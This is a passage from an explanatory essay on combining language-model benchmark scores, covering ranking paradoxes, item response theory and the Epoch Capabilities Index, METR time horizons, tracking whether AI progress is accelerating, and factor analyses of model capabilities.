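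The more diverse a suite was, the easier its ranking was to change, with a correlation of 0.96 between the two measures. On GLUE, whose tasks are much alike, diversity was 0.16, and the worst combination of changes reversed 11% of model pairs. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixed common sense, mathematics and science, had a diversity of 0.82, and 54% of its pairs could be reversed. For the suites that use mean win rates, Zhang and Hardt kept the top fifth of the models and added whichever of the rest would most disturb their order. In more than half of these suites, some model moved by at least half the length of the list. The correlation with diversity was weaker for these suites, at 0.61, possibly because Zhang and Hardt had to fill in missing scores.

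These are worst cases, because Zhang and Hardt let the search scramble up to 99% of a task's answers, or more in some suites, which amounts to cutting the task's weight by a factor of a hundred. Nobody compiling a benchmark would do that by accident. But when they limited the search to scrambling half the answers, a change in weight that people could honestly disagree about, 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard still changed order, and one of the hundred models moved about 45 places. The hundred were the best of several thousand, so many of them must have been nearly equal, which makes their order easy to change.

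If all the tasks in a suite rank the models alike, any way of combining the scores will give much the same ranking, so nobody needs to decide how a point on one task compares with a point on another. The method matters when the tasks disagree, and people build broad suites to include tasks that might. Whether scores on different scales can meaningfully be combined therefore depends partly on how closely benchmark results correlate, which could differ from one group of models to the next.

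### When the rankings have structure

Universality is the Arrow condition that suits benchmarks least, because it requires a method to handle every possible combination of rankings, and real tests don't produce them all. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied which patterns of rankings avoid Arrow's impossibility result and how often those patterns occur. Zhang and Hardt treat tasks as the voters, but this study uses the metrics that HELM records on a single MMLU subject, such as accuracy and running time.

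They begin with cases that go wrong. In formal logic, three metrics rank three models like this:

| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two metrics out of three, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two out of three, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two out of three. Gordienko and colleagues searched through sets of three metrics and found circles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. Averaging the ranks removes the circles, but the order of two models can then depend again on which other models are included. In high-school world history, adding the weak model Llama-2 to a list of 15 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind two models it had ranked above. They found such reversals in 44 subjects.

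Circles cannot arise if the rankings are single-peaked, meaning that the models can be lined up so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others progressively lower in each direction away from it. No metric then ranks the middle one of any three models last. The formal-logic rankings are not single-peaked because each of the three models is last on some metric, so none of them can go in the middle. In the subject on human ageing, a newer GPT-4 is the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 is the fastest and an older GPT-4 gives the shortest answers. The older GPT-4 is never last, so it can go between the other two, and it beats each of them on two of the three metrics. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with single-peaked rankings and an odd number of voters, majority vote always gives a consistent order and satisfies Arrow's other conditions.

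Gordienko and colleagues checked 83 sets of models against 42 sets of metrics. Majority vote gave a consistent order in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. In 41% of the combinations, the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects. This share rose to 99% when every metric was a version of accuracy, but that result is less impressive because the versions differ only in how much stray text or formatting they allow. When one metric was accuracy and the other two were speed and brevity, only 40% of the cases on individual subjects were single-peaked, though 81% still gave a consistent order.

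Most of the sets contained three to five models, and larger sets were less likely to pass, so a leaderboard with a hundred models is a much harder case. The study also does not establish whether the tasks in a suite, as opposed to the metrics on one task, produce single-peaked rankings. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets outside language, only 4 of 80 datasets met any of the study's conditions for a safe ranking.

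Majority vote can still give a usable answer when the conditions fail. It produced a consistent ranking on 40 of those 80 datasets, and on another 21 it found one model that beat all the others. For the remaining 19, Gordienko and colleagues suggest reporting the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside it, and leaving the choice within the group to someone who knows what the model will be used for. On 18 of the 19, this group left out at least one model.

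## Estimating one capability score from many benchmarks

Averages and voting rules work best when every model has taken every test, but real tables of scores have gaps. Developers stop running a benchmark once it saturates, and few people run old models on new tests, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no benchmark in common. One way to handle these gaps is to treat each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty as unknowns, then estimate the values that best fit all the scores at once.

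### Item response theory

The method, called item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its simplest form, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the pupil's ability θ minus the question's difficulty β:

P(correct) = σ(θ − β), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A pupil whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, two units to 88% and three to 95%.

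Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same curve to whole benchmarks:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

- score(m, b) is the score, from 0 to 1, that model m should get on benchmark b.
- C_m is the model's capability, which is the same number whatever the benchmark.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability at which a model scores 50%.
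- α_b is the benchmark's slope. It is steep if the tasks are all about equally hard, because a model that can do one of them can do most of them, and shallow if they range from easy to very hard.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives GPT-5 a capability of 150 on Epoch's scale. It gives ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. The gap of 4.6 multiplied by the slope is 0.97, and σ(0.97) is about 0.72, so a model with GPT-5's capability should score 72%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same model should score 59%. A model with a capability of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. The same ten-point increase in capability therefore raises the predicted score by 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 20 on WeirdML. A plain average counts a percentage point on either benchmark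 equally, whereas this method estimates from the data how much capability a point on each represents.

Ho and colleagues used benchmark totals because developers often don't publish results for individual questions. With totals, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would double its weight, even though no answer had changed. *Messier* (2026) instead fits Rasch's original formula to individual tasks from a different mix of benchmarks. Its ranking of 74 models has a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's published ranking, which is somewhat reassuring.

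### Linking models that never took the same test

Suppose two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, each have a slope of 1. Model X has taken only Easy and model Z only Hard, and both scored 73%, so their averages are equal. A third model, Y, took both and scored 88% on Easy and 50% on Hard. Y's capability is therefore 2 units above Easy's difficulty and equal to Hard's, so Hard is 2 units harder than Easy. A score of 73% puts X 1 unit above Easy and Z 1 unit above Hard, so Z is 2 units more capable than X. The formula also predicts that X would score 27% on Hard and Z would score 95% on Easy.

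When only one model has scores on both benchmarks, anything odd about that model distorts the comparison. If Y's developer had trained it on Easy's questions, Easy would look easier than it is, and Z's estimated lead over X would be too large. Ho and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. A developer may also bias the estimates by publishing only flattering results. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running some tests itself and by using independent leaderboards, which report results whether they are good or bad.

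A score's influence on the estimate depends on where it falls on the curve. For a model that scores μ, the expected score rises with capability at a rate of α_b · μ(1 − μ), which is 0.25α_b at a score of 50% and about 0.05α_b at 95%. In a least-squares fit, each score's influence on the model's estimated capability is proportional to this rate. A benchmark therefore loses most of its influence on the leading models' estimates as it saturates, without anyone having to remove it, whereas standardising scores before averaging increases a benchmark's influence as it saturates.

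### Fitting the values

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their algorithm starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It computes the scores those values imply, then adjusts all the values together to minimize the sum of the squared differences between implied and actual scores. A mild penalty on large values keeps the estimates from becoming extreme. The fit takes a few seconds and doesn't use release dates or the computing power used in training.

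The scores alone don't determine all the values. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because the gaps between capabilities and difficulties stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Someone therefore has to choose the zero and the unit, as with a temperature scale. Ho and colleagues did this by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning about sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. That left 253 values to estimate, with about five scores per value.

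On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. In a second fit that included older data, GPT-4 scored about 0.6 units higher than GPT-3, and GPT-5 about 1.0 units higher than GPT-4. Many users had the impression that the first gain was larger. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second gain feel smaller, but they also warn that the data on early models are limited.

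How the two steps compare depends on the assumed curve. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about as well as the S-curve, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864. Epoch describes its scale as linear, meaning that ten points should "in theory" be equally impressive anywhere on it. The scores don't establish that, and the objection that capability has no natural unit applies here too.

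The fitted scores matched the real ones with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. One number per model can therefore summarise the table fairly well, but the fit had already used these scores. Predicting a benchmark left out of the fit is a harder test, which a later section covers.

### The check against METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, measures models by the length of the tasks they can do. It times people on a set of mostly software tasks and runs models on the same set. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes at a chosen success rate, usually 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as another use of item response theory, in which human time gives the scale a unit that people outside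 the field can understand. Epoch's index has no such unit, which lets it combine benchmarks for which nobody has timed people.

Ho and colleagues took the models with published time horizons and randomly chose about 60% of them. They fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then predicted the remaining 40%. The R² was 0.85, and the line was

time horizon = exp(3.69 · C_m − 4.58).

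With the time horizon in minutes, this gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5. A capability gain of 0.19 units doubles the predicted horizon, so an error of 0.1 in a model's capability changes it by around 45%.

Repeating the exercise with the science benchmark GPQA Diamond as the only predictor gave an R² of 0.75. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, gave a higher R² than the index, 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon. Twenty of the 38 benchmarks had scores for fewer than five models with a time horizon. Among the other 18, the median R² was 0.62, and the R² for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, was negative. This is surprising because METR's tasks are also mostly software.

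The index was computed without using time horizons, so in that sense it has predictive validity here. It also covers about twice as many of METR's models as any benchmark that predicted time horizons better. The differences in R² are less informative than they look, because each benchmark's R² comes from a different set of models, and the set can be small. FrontierMath had only ten models, so holding back 40% of them left four to predict.

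The time span of the models is a bigger problem. Both capability and time horizons rose steeply between 2023 and 2025, and any two quantities that rise together will correlate strongly. An R² of 0.85 shows that the index separates generations of models, but not how well it separates models released in the same month. Because the split was random, the models to be predicted were released around the same time as models used for fitting, so the test filled gaps in a known trend and did not forecast new models. The time horizons are also uncertain. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found that four different growth curves fit METR's data equally well but give different forecasts.

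### Where a single number misses

Ho and colleagues assume that one number can describe a model's capability. They acknowledge that it can't, but they wanted to see how far the simplest version would go. The errors show where the assumption fails. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the fit predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, where models work out locations from pictures, Gemini models beat their predicted scores and several Claude models fell short. This is probably because Anthropic had concentrated more on code and Google more on images. A separate analysis at Epoch identified this pattern as a second dimension in the scores, which the next section discusses.

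The fit probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks. When the best models score 2% on a test, all the data lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where it is hard to distinguish a test that is much too hard for current models from one that models are about to start solving. Forecasts that use these difficulties would tend to predict too late a date for models to master the newest benchmarks.

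The authors also checked whether developers' attention to particular benchmarks inflated the results. They compared benchmarks on which a leading laboratory had published a score with benchmarks on which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, or between two and three months of progress at the rate they measured, but a gap of that size could easily have arisen by chance. The test is weak because publishing a score on a benchmark is a crude sign of having trained for it.

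### The public index today

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks in the current fit and reports scores for 264 models. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. Epoch leaves out benchmarks that produce Elo ratings because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

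In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) describes a recent change in how Epoch fits the index. Epoch now computes a range of plausible values for each model, instead of a single best set of values, and publishes the mean with a 90% interval. Each benchmark now has its own noise level, so erratic benchmarks count for less. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify.

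The new method cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of these values affects the capability estimates. The S-curve is so flat near the top that small differences in score correspond to large differences in capability. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a model needs 11 more points of capability to raise its expected score from 99% to 99.9%. A model's other scores limit how much this can raise its estimate, but a leading model with several perfect scores may have few others that are informative.

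Most current models have settings for how much they reason before answering, and their scores vary with the setting. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that Epoch rescales scores so that guessing earns zero, then takes each model's highest score on each benchmark across all settings. The published capability score can therefore combine results from several settings, some of them expensive, and a buyer who runs the model at low effort should expect worse performance. Taking the maximum also slightly favours models that people have tested at many settings, because the best of five noisy results tends to be higher than the best of two.

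Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record score of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. The previous leader was GPT-6 Astra with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Lee broke those scores down by field in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, meaning that it did as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with an overall score of 170. It scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

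### The 2025 forecast and what followed

Ho and colleagues found that the capability of record-setting models was rising by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The rate did not depend much on the choice of benchmarks: when they dropped some at random and refitted 100 times, the median rate was 0.54. Extending this trend gave a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028, which their formula converts to a time horizon of 17 weeks.

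Comparing this forecast with later results requires converting the units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were 0.84 units apart on the original scale and are 20 points apart on the public one, so 0.55 units is roughly 13 points. Epoch AI has since measured a rise of 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026 among record-setting reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. More than half of that period came before the forecast, so some of the agreement was guaranteed.

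A fairer test starts from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 and adds 13 points a year. That gives 161 for June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. It gives between 166 and 167 for November, when Fable 5.2 scored 174. The forecast was close for ten months and then too low. Epoch's own trend did only a little better. It gave 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174, so the new record is at the top of that range.

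Ho and colleagues refitted the line to the data available in September 2024 and showed that a forecast made then would have erred in the same direction. OpenAI released its first reasoning models that month, and even a straight line that fits past scores well can't account for a new training method. Epoch estimates the rate for models without such reasoning at 6 points a year, less than half the later rate.

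### Four abilities instead of one

A single capability score works much less well for comparing people with models than for comparing models with each other, because no single order of difficulty fits both groups. Most people score close to 100% on ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse.

In August 2026 researchers outside Epoch rebuilt the index with four abilities for each test-taker. They entered groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, alongside the models. The expected score became

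g_b + (1 − g_b) · σ(Σ_k a_bk θ_mk − d_b).

Here θ_mk is test-taker m's level of ability k, a_bk is how much that ability counts on benchmark b, d_b is its difficulty and g_b is the score from guessing. Because the formula adds the abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, August 2026 | Projection |
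|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every group | Already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists | Above committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, visual physics puzzles | Above average people, below experts | Level with experts in a field by spring 2027 |
| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly saturated tests | Below people | None |

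The four-ability version predicts left-out scores much better than the single-ability version does, and it gives several dates for reaching "human level" instead of one. But the models' lead over experts in science largely reflects breadth of recall, since the questions range across whole fields and even a specialist knows only part of one. Nobody has run the latest models on the legacy tests, so humans may no longer lead on them.

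The estimates are also less stable than those for a single ability. Scores fill only 6% of the table, or about six per test-taker, and at first repeated fits produced different sets of abilities. The fits became more consistent after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each release in a model family tends to improve on the one before. Even then, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups differently from the other six, and in those four the best models had not yet overtaken average people in fluid intelligence. The method may not reliably show how fast models are improving, because the second assumption builds in some improvement wherever a recent model has few scores.

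### Watching the slope for signs of acceleration

A scale that spans several years lets people check whether progress is speeding up. This matters especially to safety researchers because if AI systems take over much of AI research, each generation could shorten the time needed to build the next, leaving developers and governments less time to respond to new dangers.

Ho and colleagues tested whether the index could give early warning of an acceleration in capability. They simulated models whose rate of capability growth suddenly doubled while benchmark difficulty kept rising at the old rate. They fitted a line with one bend to the record-setting models and compared the slopes on either side. With moderate noise in the scores, the method detected the change within two to three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed. If one period in ten contained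 a real acceleration and the method caught every one, only about 23% of its alarms would be correct. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

In the real data, they found that the slope rose in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That is a ratio of 1.95, just short of their threshold of 2. Epoch's later figures of 6 and 14 points a year imply a ratio of 2.3. Epoch links that change to reasoning models, so a steeper slope can come from a better training method even if AI did none of the research.

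Anthropic brought the measure into its own safety assessments with the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that reports the model's test results and risks. One question was whether AI assistance had doubled the company's rate of progress. Anthropic built a private version of the index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Unlike Epoch, it treats each reasoning setting as a separate model, and for the trend it uses the best setting of each model that set a new high. It then tried bending the line at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the system card, transcribes the slopes in points a year:

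| Bend placed at | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

All three versions show faster progress, but how much faster depends heavily on where the line bends. The largest ratio depends on a single model, Mythos Preview, the only one that comes after Opus 4.6.

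Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up and gave four reasons for thinking that AI was not the cause. It interviewed the staff involved and traced the gains to human research, done without much help from the models of the time. This is the most direct evidence, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic kept the details confidential, though some external reviewers saw more. The company also reported that when staff followed up early accounts of Mythos Preview making major research contributions, the contributions were smaller than first described.

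A third argument was about productivity. Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would make overall progress less than twice as fast, because experiments also need computing power, and that doubling the pace would take a gain roughly ten times larger. The calculation depends on the company's own estimate of how far extra research effort speeds up progress.

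Anthropic's remaining argument was that any help from AI in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the slope could not show what Mythos Preview itself would contribute. This is a fair reason not to attribute the bend to Mythos Preview. But the delay is a serious weakness in an early-warning system, because the index can reflect a model's effect on research only after its successors exist.

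The system card concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, though with "less confidence than for any prior model". Anthropic relied most on its staff's daily experience with the model, rather than on the index. To them, the model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones.

It stated several limits of the measurement. The trend has few data points, and another reasonable choice of benchmarks could raise or lower the new model's capability score. Few tests connect the internal results with the public ones, so the capability scores are not comparable with Epoch's. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left a wide margin of error. Under Epoch's formula for noise in benchmark scores, a score of 95% leaves about 2.3 times as much uncertainty about a model's capability as a score of 50%, and a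 score of 99% leaves about five times as much.

Anthropic's next releases did little to settle whether the faster pace would last. The company placed Claude Opus 4.7 about 1 point above the earlier trend, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) reported in the Claude Opus 4.8 system card that this model did not advance beyond Mythos Preview either. The method counts only models that set a new high, so neither release added a data point to the trend line. On Epoch's public scale, Claude Fable 5 was almost exactly on trend in June, and Fable 5.2 was 6 points above it in November. It will take several more record-setting models to distinguish a lasting acceleration from one unusually good model. If AI systems doing AI research are the cause, they will have been at work for months by then.

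## Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

One capability number can summarise a large table of results only if the benchmarks mostly agree about which models are better. Epoch AI measured that agreement across the benchmarks in its database, keeping only those that had at least five models in common with each of the others. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch's notes on the analysis give those two figures the other way round. But in its summary Epoch describes correlations as nearly as high across categories as within them, which fits only if 0.79 is the figure within categories.)

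A model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as a second mathematics test would. Some of these correlations between benchmarks are based on only a handful of models, and a wide spread of release dates inflates others, a problem the next section discusses.

The main evidence that benchmark scores have a common cause is that they rise together. Several causes are possible, though, and they lead to different predictions about how a model will do on a task that nobody has tested.

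### Components and factors in a small table

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports the correlations among 12 tests across 591 models. Four of the tests are enough to show how the statistical methods work.

| | Word problems | Mathematics | US history | European history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
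| Mathematics | 0.80 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| US history | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.97 |
| European history | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1 |

Principal component analysis standardises the scores and then finds the weighted sum of them that varies most from model to model, called the first component. Here its weights are 0.47, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, so it is nearly a plain average. It accounts for 84% of the variance in the four tests. The second component accounts for as much of the remaining variance as possible, here 11% of the total. Its weights are 0.71 and 0.28 on the two mathematics tests and −0.46 on each history test, so it is higher for models that are better at mathematics than at history.

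When all the correlations between tests are positive, the first principal component must have positive weights on every test, whatever made the correlations positive. Finding such a component is therefore not a discovery in itself.

Factor analysis goes further and proposes a hidden variable behind the scores. With one factor g, a model's standardised score on test i is

score_i = λ_i · g + e_i,

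where the loading λ_i says how strongly the test depends on g, and e_i is everything peculiar to that test, including luck and odd formatting. Principal component analysis has no such term, so the quirks of individual tests leak into its components.

If the formula is right, the correlation between tests i and j is λ_i · λ_j. We can check this by splitting the four tests into two pairs and multiplying the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other. The three possible splits should give the same product, because each product equals all four loadings multiplied together. From the table, the products are 0.67 × 0.80 = 0.54, 0.68 × 0.78 = 0.53 and 0.80 × 0.97 = 0.78. The first two agree but the third doesn't, so one factor can't produce this table.

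A bifactor model allows for this by keeping the general factor and adding narrower factors, independent of it, that affect only some of the tests. If the two history tests share a factor of their own, general loadings of 0.83, 0.97, 0.81 and 0.82 reproduce every correlation except the one between the history tests, where they give 0.66 instead of 0.97. The history factor accounts for the remaining 0.31. The general factor accounts for 74% of the variance, less than the first principal component's 84%, because that component also included some of the variance that only the history tests share.

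The opposite assumption fits the same table equally well. If the mathematics tests have a factor of their own instead, general loadings of 0.69, 0.80, 0.98 and 0.99 reproduce the correlations. The history tests are then almost pure measures of general ability, as the mathematics tests were under the first assumption. Adding more tests narrows the choice, but the method can only find hidden variables that *could* have produced the correlations.

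### The first studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply factor analysis to language models in this way, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. Across 29 models and 27 tasks from HELM, they found a mean correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning, accounted for 82% of the variance. The fit was poor by the usual standards, as expected with so few models, but a second method better suited to small samples gave similar results.

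The factors were correlated with each other, at between 0.22 and 0.51, so the study doesn't rule out a general factor above them. But a general factor alone would not easily explain why models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting text (−0.50).

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard and removed near-duplicates to get their 591. The mean correlation among their 12 tests was 0.73, well above the 0.45 to 0.50 that psychologists find among tests of human ability. They had expected four abilities from the theory of human intelligence: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular domains. A model with these four abilities failed because some of its estimated variances were negative. A bifactor model with a general factor and a narrower factor for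 reading and knowledge fitted acceptably, once they allowed three pairs of very similar tests to share variance beyond what the two factors explained. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

Part of the contrast with people comes from how models are tested. Models don't tire, so their tests can have hundreds of questions, and the scores contain little noise. Among the six shortest tests, the mean correlation was 0.63, still above the human figure. The tests were also all text, whereas human batteries include tasks such as mentally rotating shapes.

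### Why the number of factors keeps changing

Later studies have found between one and eight factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors among 60 models on 44 tasks. These include long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning.

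Much of the disagreement comes from the rule for when to stop adding factors. The single-factor study used parallel analysis, which generates random data of the same shape and keeps only the factors larger than those in the random data. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps any factor that explains more than one test's share of the variance, and also required the factors to explain 85% of the variance in total. With 44 tasks, one task's share is only 2.3%. If the first factor explains 75%, the 85% target guarantees at least one more. In the table of four tests above, Kaiser's rule keeps one component and the 85% target keeps two.

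The number of factors also depends on the choice of tests. Ten benchmarks that developers all treat as measures of intelligence are less likely to produce separate factors than 44 tasks that range from legal contracts to casual dialogue. Analysts can also rotate a solution, redistributing the same explained variance so that each factor depends on a few tests. This breaks up a general factor that was present before the rotation. Maimon and colleagues accept that eight isn't the only correct number of factors. The number reflects how finely somebody chose to divide the correlations, so it isn't a count of abilities inside the models.

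### Four explanations

Suppose a large general factor is there. These things could produce it:

- **One ability.** Something inside the models, such as skill at reasoning or at picking up patterns, helps with nearly every task.
- **Size.** Larger models do better on almost everything, so any sample that mixes small and large ones will show scores rising together.
- **Effort on every front.** Developers work on mathematics, coding, science and office tasks at the same time, and a well-funded developer makes progress on all of them.
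- **Shared formats.** Many benchmarks use the same kinds of question and the same ways of marking, and some models handle those better than others.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. The difference between them matters to a forecaster because a common ability would carry over to an untested task, while skill at multiple-choice questions would not.

### The "deep" and "contingent" worlds

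Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a thought experiment to contrast two explanations for why scores rise together. In the "deep" world, one ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, so a model that improves gets better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities, so developers work on all of them.

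Suppose a county archive wants a model to index parish registers in a dialect that no AI company has thought about. If scores on different benchmarks rise together because of an underlying general ability, the archivist can choose the model with the highest average and expect it to be good at this too. But if the average reflects how hard each developer has worked on what other customers wanted, it is little help in predicting how well a model will index the registers.

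Epoch ran a principal component analysis on the data behind its index, using only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component had positive weights of similar size on many benchmarks and accounted for about half the variance. The second component was only borderline significant. It had positive weights on tasks where a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights on video, visual physics and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so it was named "Claudiness".

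Epoch counts this as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic worked on agentic coding, and its models became excellent at it but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch admits that the evidence is weak, because the component is barely distinguishable from noise and the analysis filled in many missing scores from similar models. The evidence also counts against only the pure form of the deep world, since a strong common ability could exist alongside a few specialities.

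To test whether the general component is deep or contingent, Epoch proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, which no developer has trained for, and checking whether it correlates with that component. We would expect a correlation if the component is deep, but would have no reason to expect one if it is contingent. The test is difficult to run because outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't tell what counts as unusual. People also pay more attention to new benchmarks on which the best models do badly, which biases the sample of unusual benchmarks towards those that break the pattern.

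Developers could run a cleaner test because they know what they trained their models on. They could train separate copies of one model on a single subject each, such as mathematics or coding, and measure how much each copy's scores in other subjects change. If a shared underlying ability makes benchmark scores rise together, those scores should all rise.

### How much is model size?

Kearns suspected that the general factor in the earlier studies mostly measured model size. He used the scores of 4,395 models from the second version of Hugging Face's leaderboard on 19 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks range from spotting sarcasm to tracking objects as people swap them.

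The mean rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve for each task to predict a model's score from its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network, the usual measure of its size). When he subtracted these predictions from the scores and correlated the remainders, the mean fell to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the agreement between tasks, but most of it remained after this adjustment.

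An ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance shared across tasks. Although the analysis did not include model size, the factor correlated with parameter count (R² = 0.474). Kearns then built a combined model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores along an S-curve, with an error term for each task. In this model, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. They correspond roughly to simple parsing and counting, to common sense and multi-step logic, and to keeping track of a changing situation. The last is present mainly in the largest models. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion, a stand-in for scale.

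His own results don't support so strong a conclusion. He also fitted a version with the S-curve but without size, and its three main factors took almost the same shares as in the version with size (41%, 37% and 14%). So the curve broke up the dominant factor, and adding size changed little. Size also leaves more than half of the general factor's variation unexplained (R² = 0.474).

Size and ability also aren't competing explanations if making a network larger makes it more capable, because size is then a cause of ability. If someone adjusted pianists' competition results for hours of practice, their scores on different pieces would agree less, but that wouldn't mean musical skill is an illusion.

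Kearns also tested his combined model by prediction. He left out each task in turn and estimated capabilities from the other 18. He used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to work out how those capabilities relate to the missing task, then predicted the top 20%'s scores on it. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a rival method based on principal components and 3.561 for model size alone. The much larger error for size alone is good evidence that a model's scores on some benchmarks carry information about its scores on others beyond what its size provides.

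The advantage over principal components is much less secure. The combined model did better on 12 of 19 tasks, and if each task were a coin flip, it would win at least 12 about 18% of the time. One task, which involves working out when somebody could have visited a place, accounts for about 70% of the gap between the averages. Kearns reports that the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.637).

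### Four thousand models that aren't

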